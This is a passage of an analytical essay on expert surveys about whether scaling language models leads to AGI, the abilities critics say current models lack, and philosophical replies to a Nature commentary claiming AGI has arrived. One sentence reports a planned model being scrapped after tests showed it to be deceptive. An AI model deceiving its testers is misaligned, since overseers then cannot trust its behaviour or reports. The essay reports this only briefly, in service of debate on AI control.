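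Grace's team also took more care over who responded. They wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at six leading venues, including AAAI's own conference. They paid respondents and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about AI risk. About 15 percent took part, which leaves plenty of room for bias, but Grace's team could measure some of it. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, for instance, were 84 percent as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did. If AAAI's questionnaire also reached too few of these researchers, its result would be somewhat too skeptical.

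The AI Impacts respondents mostly gave dates and probabilities, so their answers can't confirm or refute the 76 percent, but they do show how much wording matters. The median estimate for a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of forecasting methods that the median for the full automation of labor came more than 69 years later. The two dates should have been close together, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. AAAI might therefore have received quite different answers if it had defined AGI in its question.

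The same review raises the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field's potential. It also notes that experts have no track record in predicting AGI specifically, so nobody knows how much confidence their estimates deserve.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for predictions. They argue that such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide the variety of opinion among them. They contrast the AI Impacts survey with AAAI's, which they describe as asking scientists to consider their own field. But the AAAI question behind the 76 percent figure also required a prediction, and it was vaguer than the AI Impacts questions.

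Their own survey is larger than either, with 4,260 usable responses. They published this analysis in March 2026 but collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, so the responses are older than the AAAI report. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and 7,595 started the questionnaire. The team counts everyone who started and gives a response rate of 7.6 percent. Grace puts it at 4 percent, which matches the number of responses in the final analysis. Her figure is more useful because the people left out of the analysis didn't affect the results.

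Of these respondents, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined. This result is compatible with the AAAI survey's, since a person can believe that AGI is certain to arrive eventually and also that scaling won't produce it. If the two surveys had measured the same population perfectly, at least 27 percent of it would have held both beliefs, because 51 and 76 add up to 127.

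### Opinion since the AAAI survey

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in summer 2025. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Because many of the experts aren't AI researchers, the results aren't directly comparable with AAAI's. But the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether they have changed their minds.

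In late 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 28 percent chance to slow progress by 2030, with AI as a useful assistant that falls short of transforming society, and a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop new cures for cancer on its own. A commenter on the announcement argued that the institute had probably misreported the answers to this question, so the percentages need some caution. As reported, experts considered AI with far more than human-level ability almost as likely as AI that remains an assistant.

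The institute asked LEAP panelists about AGI itself between 20 April and 11 May 2026, more than two months after the *Nature* commentary appeared. Its demanding definition required a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

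In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 80 percent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. So in the spring of 2026 the typical panelist thought AGI in this sense was probable within the century but decades away. This doesn't necessarily contradict the commentary, which sets a much lower bar for AGI.

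LEAP had no question on whether scaling would be enough, so these answers can't show whether AAAI's 76 percent has risen or fallen. They do suggest that experts have become slightly more impressed by AI. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent.

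AI has progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software tasks would take a human expert and finds the longest ones that a model completes with 80 percent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's start and while it was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

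Forecasters had made similar errors before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. This record is only weak evidence that 2050 is also too late, because a model can improve quickly on test questions while remaining unreliable in many of the occupations that the AGI definition covers.

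A still newer survey on policy found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reported the result in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Researchers could favor this because AGI seems close or because existing systems already seem dangerous enough, so the result doesn't show how many think AGI has arrived.

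## Why many researchers think current methods fall short

The survey summary gives no reasons for the respondents' doubts about scaling, but the 24 panel members gave theirs. According to The Decoder's summary, they said current AI systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack the structured episodic memory that people have. They also saw large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview of the field, similarly lists persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities that people most often say scaling alone doesn't address.

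Much of this criticism starts from the fact that developers freeze an LLM's parameters, also called weights, once training ends. During use, only the model's context changes, meaning the instructions, conversation and documents it is given. A model can pick up a lot from its context, but its weights are unchanged when the session ends.

### The missing abilities

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill during use, after training has ended. Suppose a company hires a bookkeeper in January and sets up an LLM to do the same work. By December the bookkeeper knows which supplier always invoices twice and works faster. The LLM's weights haven't changed. It can save notes about the supplier and reread them before each task, but this helps less with skills than with facts, because skills are hard to learn by reading.

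Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but the same weights serve many abilities, so changing them to fit new material can damage old abilities. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. A good test of lasting learning would be to teach a model an invented card game over twenty sessions, take away its notes, and see whether it plays better in the twenty-first session than in the first.

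Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as a trip to Rome, including when they happened and in what order. The forum post *Real AGI* matches the kinds of human memory to the parts of an LLM system. The context serves as working memory, and updates to the weights would correspond to the slow learning of facts and habits. For episodic memory, developers usually add a store of past text and software that searches it for passages similar in meaning to the current conversation. *Real AGI* describes this as a poor implementation.

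One weakness of searching by similarity in meaning is that the results reveal little about time. A search for "kitchen budget" may return four old conversations without showing which decision replaced the others. A user could test this by working with an assistant for six months and then asking what they had decided about the kitchen before the builder's second visit, and why they changed their minds. The model's weights contain nothing about this user, so they can't supply the answer. The panel report explains that even for facts in the training data, an LLM rebuilds a memory from scattered bits of information instead of fetching it from a fixed store. Human memory also works partly by reconstruction, so this alone doesn't separate LLMs from people.

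Long-term planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a distant goal, and changing it when a step fails. An LLM produces its output one piece at a time, and nothing in that basic procedure makes it compare alternatives or go back. Small errors can also add up. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, never corrects its mistakes, and fails if it makes even one, it will complete a 100-step plan with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and a 500-step plan with probability below 1 percent. A model that could reliably catch and repair its mistakes would do much better. Organizing a conference over several months would be a good test of long-term planning, especially if the venue cancelled halfway through.

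Causal reasoning means working out what would happen after an intervention. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. In researchers' notation, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than the ordinary chance of a storm. The panel report's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only observes will typically learn the first kind of relationship, whereas one that acts can test and revise what it has learned about causes.

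LLMs learn mostly by observing text. That text includes many descriptions of experiments, so a model can learn secondhand that barometers don't cause storms. Skeptics doubt that models can discover causes nobody has written down. To test this, an examiner could give a model control of an unfamiliar machine with a dozen switches and hidden wiring, then ask it to predict what will happen when someone removes a part. Memory of similar machines wouldn't be enough, so the model would have to choose informative experiments. Even if it succeeded, it would need continual learning to retain what it discovered.

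Acting in the physical world adds perception, movement and time pressure. A recipe describes how to crack an egg but not how the shell feels just before it breaks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an October MIT Technology Review article, says that the most advanced robots learn from human demonstrations and are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In one early sign of improvement, π0.7, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence, nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. An obvious test is to ask a robot to make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

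Not all researchers think AI needs a robot body. Among survey respondents who answered the questions on embodied AI, 52 percent called robotics useful for embodied AI research and only 20 percent called it essential.

### Plausible reasoning and reasoning with guarantees

The panel report devotes a whole chapter to reasoning, which The Decoder's list doesn't include as a single item. The chapter's complaint is mainly about reliability. Sound formal reasoning guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true, while plausible reasoning leads to one that is probably right. The chapter calls LLMs' results remarkable but classes their reasoning as plausible, "with no guarantees".

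Suppose a hospital needs a schedule for 40 nurses in which nobody works two nights in a row and every ward always has a senior nurse on duty. A constraint solver, a program built for such problems, represents each rule explicitly and searches the possible schedules, discarding whole groups at once when they break a rule. Any schedule it returns will satisfy all the rules, and if no such schedule exists, a solver that searches exhaustively can prove that. An LLM might also write a good schedule, but someone would have to check that it followed the rules.

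The guarantee covers only the step from premises to conclusion. If the manager forgets to enter a nurse's vacation, the solver may schedule her for those days. Still, engineers rely on formal methods to verify computer chips, software and communications protocols, where one overlooked case can be very expensive.

This is a strong argument against trusting an unchecked LLM with a safety-critical system, which is the panel's main concern. It is a weaker argument about AGI, because people can't guarantee their reasoning either. According to the chapter, reasoning with guarantees is hard for humans, and AI researchers pursued it partly to compensate for human weaknesses. Only 37.4 percent of respondents said a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, while 72.5 percent said it needs the ability to provide explanations.

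### The case for symbolic methods

Many of the same respondents nevertheless wanted a large symbolic component. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning needs. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent, or about 160 people, said at least half, including 24.8 percent who said three quarters or more. The other 38.2 percent said a quarter or less.

None of the answers in those last figures fall between 25 and 50 percent, so respondents probably had to choose from a few fixed percentages. Someone who thought the answer was 40 percent would have had to choose 25 or 50. It is also unclear whether the percentage measures the share of the program's code, of its computing time or of the useful work, and these could differ enormously for the same system.

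Symbolic methods are appealing because they store each fact and rule separately, so a programmer can correct one without disturbing the rest and can trace a conclusion back to the rules that produced it. Neural networks are much better at handling ordinary language and messy data. Combining the two would ideally give a system both strengths, and 76.9 percent of survey respondents rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

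A recent example of such a combination comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step by fixed logical rules. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

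Lean guarantees correctness, as supporters of symbolic methods can fairly point out, but it only accepts or rejects the steps it receives, and finding those steps was the hard part. If this system counts as half symbolic, developers can quite easily add what the 61.8 percent were asking for to an LLM. Otherwise, a mostly neural system has done extremely difficult reasoning. The combination is harder to use outside mathematics and software, because nobody can state in Lean what makes an apology sincere or a business plan sensible.

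Researchers can doubt scaling without favoring symbolic AI. When AAAI asked how to make AI systems more factual, the most popular option was research on new neural network architectures, which 73 percent rated important or very important. External fact-checking tools came second, at 70 percent.

### Rossi, Kambhampati, Russell, Brooks and LeCun

Francesca Rossi favors combining language models with symbolic components. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for Rossi's employer, IBM, that came out around the time of the survey, she complains that AI models could solve very hard olympiad problems but failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She suggests that a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component might then check whether it makes logical sense. IBM was studying this kind of design in a project inspired by psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between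 fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. In January 2026 Rossi was moderating AAAI's video discussions of the panel report, and she doesn't appear to have announced a change of mind since.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who co-chaired the reasoning chapter, gives symbolic methods a larger role. In a 2023 paper that the chapter on factuality cites, he and three colleagues used an LLM to write a formal description of a task, then had a conventional planning program find the plan. The symbolic part did the planning, whereas in Rossi's example it only checks an answer. In January, Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, introduced a video in which Kambhampati and Holger Hoos, another chair of the reasoning chapter, discussed topics including planning, guarantees and why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning. The last topic contrasts with IBM's project, and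 the choice of topics suggests that Kambhampati's concerns hadn't changed much.

Stuart Russell is more worried about people building systems they don't understand. According to TechSpot, he criticized the vast investment in scaling in 2025 because it came without a comparable effort to understand the systems. He also co-chaired the panel report's chapter on ethics and safety, which includes the question of whether anyone can formally verify that a neural network is safe.

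Russell's public comments in 2026 have concerned control more than the limits of scaling. After OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive, Russell said, "I think it's about time". His broader worry is in the headline of that interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. This worry is consistent with his doubts about scaling, because a poor route to general intelligence can still produce dangerous systems.

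Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, has emphasized the physical world for decades. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, cited in the embodied AI chapter, argued that a simple robot does better by continually sensing its surroundings than by building a detailed internal model of them. In 2025 he published an essay on his blog titled *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. On 1 January 2018 he made a set of technology predictions with dates attached, and he was still scoring them publicly on 1 January 2026. Nothing suggests that he has become a supporter of scaling.

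Yann LeCun also thinks the physical world is the main obstacle, but his remedy is almost the opposite of Brooks's 1991 proposal. He wants AI systems to have better internal models of the world, learned by neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build these "world models" at a startup called AMI, and that he considers LLMs a dead end. His world models would let a system compare the likely results of its options before acting. The title of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of his September 2026 conference talk, indicates that he thinks predicting pixels is the wrong goal. His approach, JEPA, instead predicts a more abstract summary of what comes next.

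LeCun supports his position with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text described earlier, at about three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

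16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By the age of four, a child has received about as much data through vision alone as a large language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, and children who are born blind grow up intelligent without any of this visual data. The argument also covers only text, while developers already train many leading models on images too. The comparison is stronger evidence that text leaves out a lot of information than that general intelligence requires that information.

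LeCun's opinion has, if anything, become firmer. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepts that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in such tasks. That explanation fits less well with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced a few weeks later, since mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 160 years. LeCun now has a company whose success depends on world models, so his forecasts warrant the same caution as those of people selling LLMs.

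### From a missing ability to a limit of the method

The doubters argue that general intelligence requires an ability that current models lack, and that this lack comes from the method rather than the size of the models. They conclude that scaling up the method won't produce general intelligence.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) applies this reasoning to six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard maintains that LLMs have made no progress on any of them and that the field is therefore no closer to AGI than before. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025), a paper from AAAI's own conference, extends the doubt to deep neural networks in general, which would count against LeCun's world models too.

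The third premise needs the most support, and its support is strongest for continual learning. If nothing changes the weights during use, making the model ten times larger won't make them change. The support is much weaker for planning and causal reasoning, because frozen weights don't prevent a model from comparing plans or designing an experiment within its context. The evidence there is mostly that earlier models did badly, and a larger or better-trained model might not.

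*A Definition of AGI*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, with 100 percent representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have made no progress. But the paper also finds a critical deficit in storing long-term memories, where progress is effectively zero according to the blog post *Continual Learning*. A model's total score can therefore double without any narrowing of a specific gap.

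Others expect the gaps in today's models to close. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* goes through the weak areas and estimates how big an advance each would need. It compares earlier models' vision to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognize a dog but not to count its spots. Newer models see better but still have trouble with spatial reasoning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with the doubters about several gaps but treats them as things to work on. These include continual learning and world models, according to the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*.

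Developers can also work around a gap without changing the model. They can add planning steps and external memory through a harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Mowshowitz is impatient with attempts to list AI's limits. In *AI #197* (2026), writing about recent advances in cryptography, he says that anyone who claims AI will only do a certain list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise".

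The panel report is consistent with this reply. According to its chapter on embodied AI, researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for a human-level agent, and there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one. The panel's doubts are therefore compatible with a new idea leading to AGI fairly soon.

The reply is less useful to Chen and colleagues. Their claim is about the LLMs of early 2026, so later systems acquiring the missing abilities wouldn't support it. They need to show either that those models already had the abilities or that general intelligence doesn't require them.

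## Whether performance is evidence of general intelligence

Some critics of the commentary think that no list of successes can establish general intelligence, because a system without it might produce the same answers. If they are right, a model could behave as if it had every ability that the AAAI panel found missing and still not be AGI.

Chen and colleagues don't appear to have answered these critics in print. In the abstract for his talk at the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute, Chen says that LLMs are AGI even by Turing's standards, but he doesn't address the objections. Anyone who wants to defend the commentary has to rely on its text and on older arguments in philosophy.

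### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues redefined AGI and confused performance on tasks with intelligence. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, Capraro studies human behavior at the University of Milan-Bicocca, and Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who writes about AI and cognitive science. Their response appeared in *Nature*, and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is posted on Marcus's website.

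The three critics base their first charge on the history of the term. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The critics argue that AGI originally meant this kind of flexible competence, even in unfamiliar situations, and that some people now use the term for broad success on tests. They add that current models have no lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up problems and correct the results.

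A supporter could correctly reply that Chen and colleagues state their standard openly and that researchers have never agreed on one. That only partly addresses the criticism, because someone who learned the term from Legg and Hutter would take "AGI has arrived" to mean more than the commentary argues for. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about what "AGI" means.

Capraro's summary, quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), is that claims that AGI has arrived "confuse benchmark performance with capability to handle novelty". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Marcus and his co-authors say that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial questions that resemble them. They also cite a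 study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. If a model can answer a question about a scan without seeing the scan, its score doesn't measure how well it reads scans.

A supporter can accept all of this and ask for better tests. The commentary doesn't depend on any single benchmark, and it puts the Turing test at the lowest of its three levels. The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI-driven automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but companies can be slow to use a capable system.

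The critics also argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and the birds then sorted pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly, because pigeons do badly at almost everything else we would ask of a reasoner. That judgment also relies on behavior, so the example supports testing many different abilities, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

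In a more relevant study, Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked people and LLMs to judge the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions. The two groups often gave the same verdict but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. This overconfidence is a defect, but it is visible in the models' answers, so a good enough behavioral test would detect it. To show that behavior can't settle whether a system is intelligent, the critics need an example of one that behaves perfectly and still has no intelligence.

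### Block's look-up table

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block starts by limiting the conversation to an hour of typing. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations could take place in that hour. He then imagines a huge team of programmers going through all of them and keeping every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

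They store these conversations in a machine that can do nothing except search them. Suppose a judge types "How was your trip?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with those words, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Wet, mostly." The judge asks where she stayed. The machine finds the conversations that begin with exactly these three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the judge says.

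The machine therefore has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that sensible behavior isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces the behavior also matters.

He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other, so in effect they are playing each other. Jones appears brilliant until someone notices the method.

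The table would be absurdly large. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter for his purpose. If someone defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, a merely conceivable machine with the capacity and no intelligence is enough to refute the definition.

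In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) challenges the view that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists wrote a program that accurately modeled a human mind. Automatic rules could in principle convert it into a table that gave the same answers, without anybody inventing the replies. McDermott thinks that if the original program had a mind, we can't simply assume that the converted version lacks one. One could also say that the thinking stopped when the conversion ended, and that the table only replays the results. McDermott admits that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it.

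But the argument doesn't show that LLMs are unintelligent. Block warns against "crude human chauvinism" and imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our movies, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks we should obviously call them intelligent. He also expects anyone who builds an intelligent machine to give it ways of learning and solving problems, and says its intelligence would then be its own. His table fails because its processing lacks "richness", a term he regrets he can't define more exactly.

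### Maudlin on how a system came about

On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used the look-up table to attack the commentary's starting definition of general intelligence, which mentions only what a system can do. More importantly, he argued that people recognize intelligence in themselves first, and attribute it to others when they have reason to believe that the others are doing something similar. Knowing that a person answered without help from a phone is part of that reason.

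Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. In an ordinary grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learn that skilled people have been filling the shelves with imitation apples, a quick look is no longer enough, even though the apples look the same. He thinks we are in a similar position with LLMs, because we know that a large team of engineers built them and that they never grew up or went to school.

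Probability theory supports him on this. The odds that something is intelligent, given how it behaves, are

prior odds × P(behavior | intelligent) / P(behavior | not intelligent)

Suppose a teacher thinks a student is as likely as not to understand a topic, and that a good essay is 100 times as likely from a student who understands it as from one who doesn't. A good essay raises the odds that the student understands to 100 to 1. If the teacher then learns that a friend writes all the student's essays, a good essay is about equally likely either way, so it is no longer evidence of understanding and the odds return to 1 to 1. Chen and colleagues are therefore too quick to say that the way we judge people applies equally to artificial systems.

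They could reply that we credit people with intelligence without inspecting their brains, and that people did so for thousands of years without knowing what brains were for. But those people knew that their neighbors had been children and had learned to talk, as they had themselves, and Maudlin's argument requires only this sort of knowledge.

The formula doesn't, however, give the probability that an LLM would behave as it does if it had no intelligence. The size of the table matters here, although Maudlin calls it "beside the point" and is right if the aim is to refute a definition. An inference to the best explanation compares explanations that could be true, and a table with 10^1500 entries can't explain anything that actually happens. McDermott reports a similar argument by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing only needed his test to work in the actual world, where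 no such table exists.

Even a model with a trillion parameters has no room to store a separate reply to every possible conversation, so it must work out most of its replies. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann 2026) reviews evidence that some artificial neurons respond to particular concepts and that LLMs contain circuits that support multi-step symbolic reasoning. This processing is much richer than searching a list, but it is harder to say whether it is rich enough to count as intelligence, because Block never set a minimum.

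Maudlin also answers that LLMs "actually prove" that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which the commentary disputes.

In a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci makes a related argument, that the known way LLMs generate text already explains what they do. Vannacci adds, in the letter and again in the Italian essay *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, that to infer intelligence we would need to show that this mechanism can't fully explain a model's behavior. This standard is too strict, because a person would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists could explain everything the person says by the activity of neurons. We can also know that developers trained a network to predict text without knowing what the network learned to do as a result.

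### Success on new problems

Even without a complete table, a model might solve a problem by using a solution memorized from its training data, either to that problem or to one very like it. Success on problems that nobody has solved before is good evidence against this, because there is no solution to memorize.

When the commentary appeared, the evidence of this kind was modest. AI systems had solved some of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A commenter at Leiter Reports quoted a new paper in which researchers warned that people had announced AI solutions to four of the problems as new, then found them already in the literature. The researchers thought it highly plausible that mathematicians had long ago found the remaining solutions too, but hadn't considered them worth publishing. Marcus and his co-authors cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view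 that the results mainly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques quickly.

That was a reasonable description of the results known in February 2026. But it doesn't distinguish the models very sharply from people, because most work by human mathematicians also recombines known ideas.

Two commenters at Leiter Reports with backgrounds in machine learning claimed more generally that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter, who has written a book that discusses the issue, replied that this distinction is hard to apply outside simple cases. On a graph with one axis, it is easy to see whether a new point falls between the old ones. Text has so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the region covered by the training data, so in that sense LLMs extrapolate constantly. The commenter thought it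 more useful to study which procedures a model has learned.

Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, gave a more concrete example of a limit. He said LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Policy or political preference sometimes influences judges, but they leave this out of the written opinions that LLMs learn from. Another commenter asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. Ignorance could explain it, because a brilliant person who had read only the published opinions would probably make the same mistake.

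These disputes are mostly about facts, and experiments can help resolve them. Part of the disagreement with Maudlin would remain even if the facts were settled. He requires a system to produce its behavior in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, and someone who knew exactly how an LLM works could still be unsure how much similarity is appropriate.

### Feser on real and simulated intelligence

Edward Feser, a philosopher who draws on the medieval Scholastic tradition, thinks it is a mistake to weigh the evidence at all. In his blog post *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (7 February 2026), he says we know from the methods computers use that they can only simulate intelligence.

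Feser compares algorithms to stage magic. Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, and nobody needs to weigh the evidence from a show to conclude that it isn't real magic, because tricks couldn't amount to real magic however impressive they were. Feser thinks the same is true of algorithms, which respond to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. The word "love" usually goes with the concept of love, so a program that keeps track of the word can write convincing sentences about love. More data will make the sentences more convincing, but in his view it will never produce understanding.

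The analogy works only if we already know that computation is the wrong kind of process to produce thought. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic, but nobody has a comparable account of which physical processes can produce thought. Neurons respond to chemical and electrical signals rather than meanings, yet people think. Someone who believes that human thought isn't entirely physical can reject this comparison between neurons and computers. Feser may well do so, since his book on human nature is titled *Immortal Souls*, but the commentary has no reason to grant that belief.

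Two readers of the post asked whether Feser's view implies that computers will never be able to do certain things. One suggested doing every human job, or making revolutionary discoveries without help. A third replied that they had missed the point, because a machine wouldn't understand what it was doing, however well it did it. If that interpretation is right, no achievement by an AI system could count against Feser's view, and the view gives us no reason to expect AI systems to achieve less. Feser and Chen could agree about everything an LLM will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

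Feser also objects to the commentary's definition for reasons that don't depend on his theory of mind. People often use "cognitive tasks" to mean tasks that require intelligence, so defining intelligence by the ability to do them is circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from a good imitation. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, because pyrite is yellow too. Feser would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

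Chen and colleagues reasonably answer that they rely more on clear cases of intelligence than on a definition. People recognized gold before chemists knew what it was made of, and they learned to tell it from pyrite by checking more properties, such as weight and hardness. Testing a machine on many kinds of task is a similar precaution. Feser's own definition doesn't settle the question either, because LLMs at least appear to use abstract concepts and draw logical conclusions. He has to add that they don't really do so, which is again the disagreement about simulation.

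### Embodiment and the shifting definition

Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues don't keep to their own standard. They first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later they consider the complaint that some of these tasks involve moving around and handling things, and they dismiss it as anthropocentric, or unfairly taking humans as the measure. But their own definition also takes humans as the measure. Story allows that an alien without a body might be intelligent, but he denies that it would have AGI by their original definition, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control.

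Will Conner noticed a similar problem in the same discussion. A brain in a vat is a plausible example of intelligence, but the commentary's argument requires it to be an example of general intelligence, and something might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

The Nature commentary does call its definition a starting point, and the word "almost" leaves room for exceptions. One could also argue that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, although deciding where to move it is. That argument is convincing for lifting a box, but less so for packing a van so that nothing breaks or working out by feel why a drawer is stuck, which take thought as well as muscle. How many of these tasks count depends on what we mean by "cognitive", but whether LLMs can do them is a matter of fact.

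Limiting the commentary's claim to mental work that people can do through a keyboard would remove the inconsistency. The narrower claim would still be remarkable, but the term "human-level intelligence" would slightly overstate it.

### Whether the question has an answer

In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus thinks that the commentary's argument goes wrong in some details but that its question is the bigger problem. He points to twentieth-century intelligence testing, where the temptation to treat intelligence as a single thing caused a good deal of confusion. If human-level intelligence is several related abilities, a machine can have some of them without the others, and there may be no simple answer to whether it has reached the human level.

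Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, support this doubt. They reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line, and expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Such a system would not be clearly more or less intelligent than a person.

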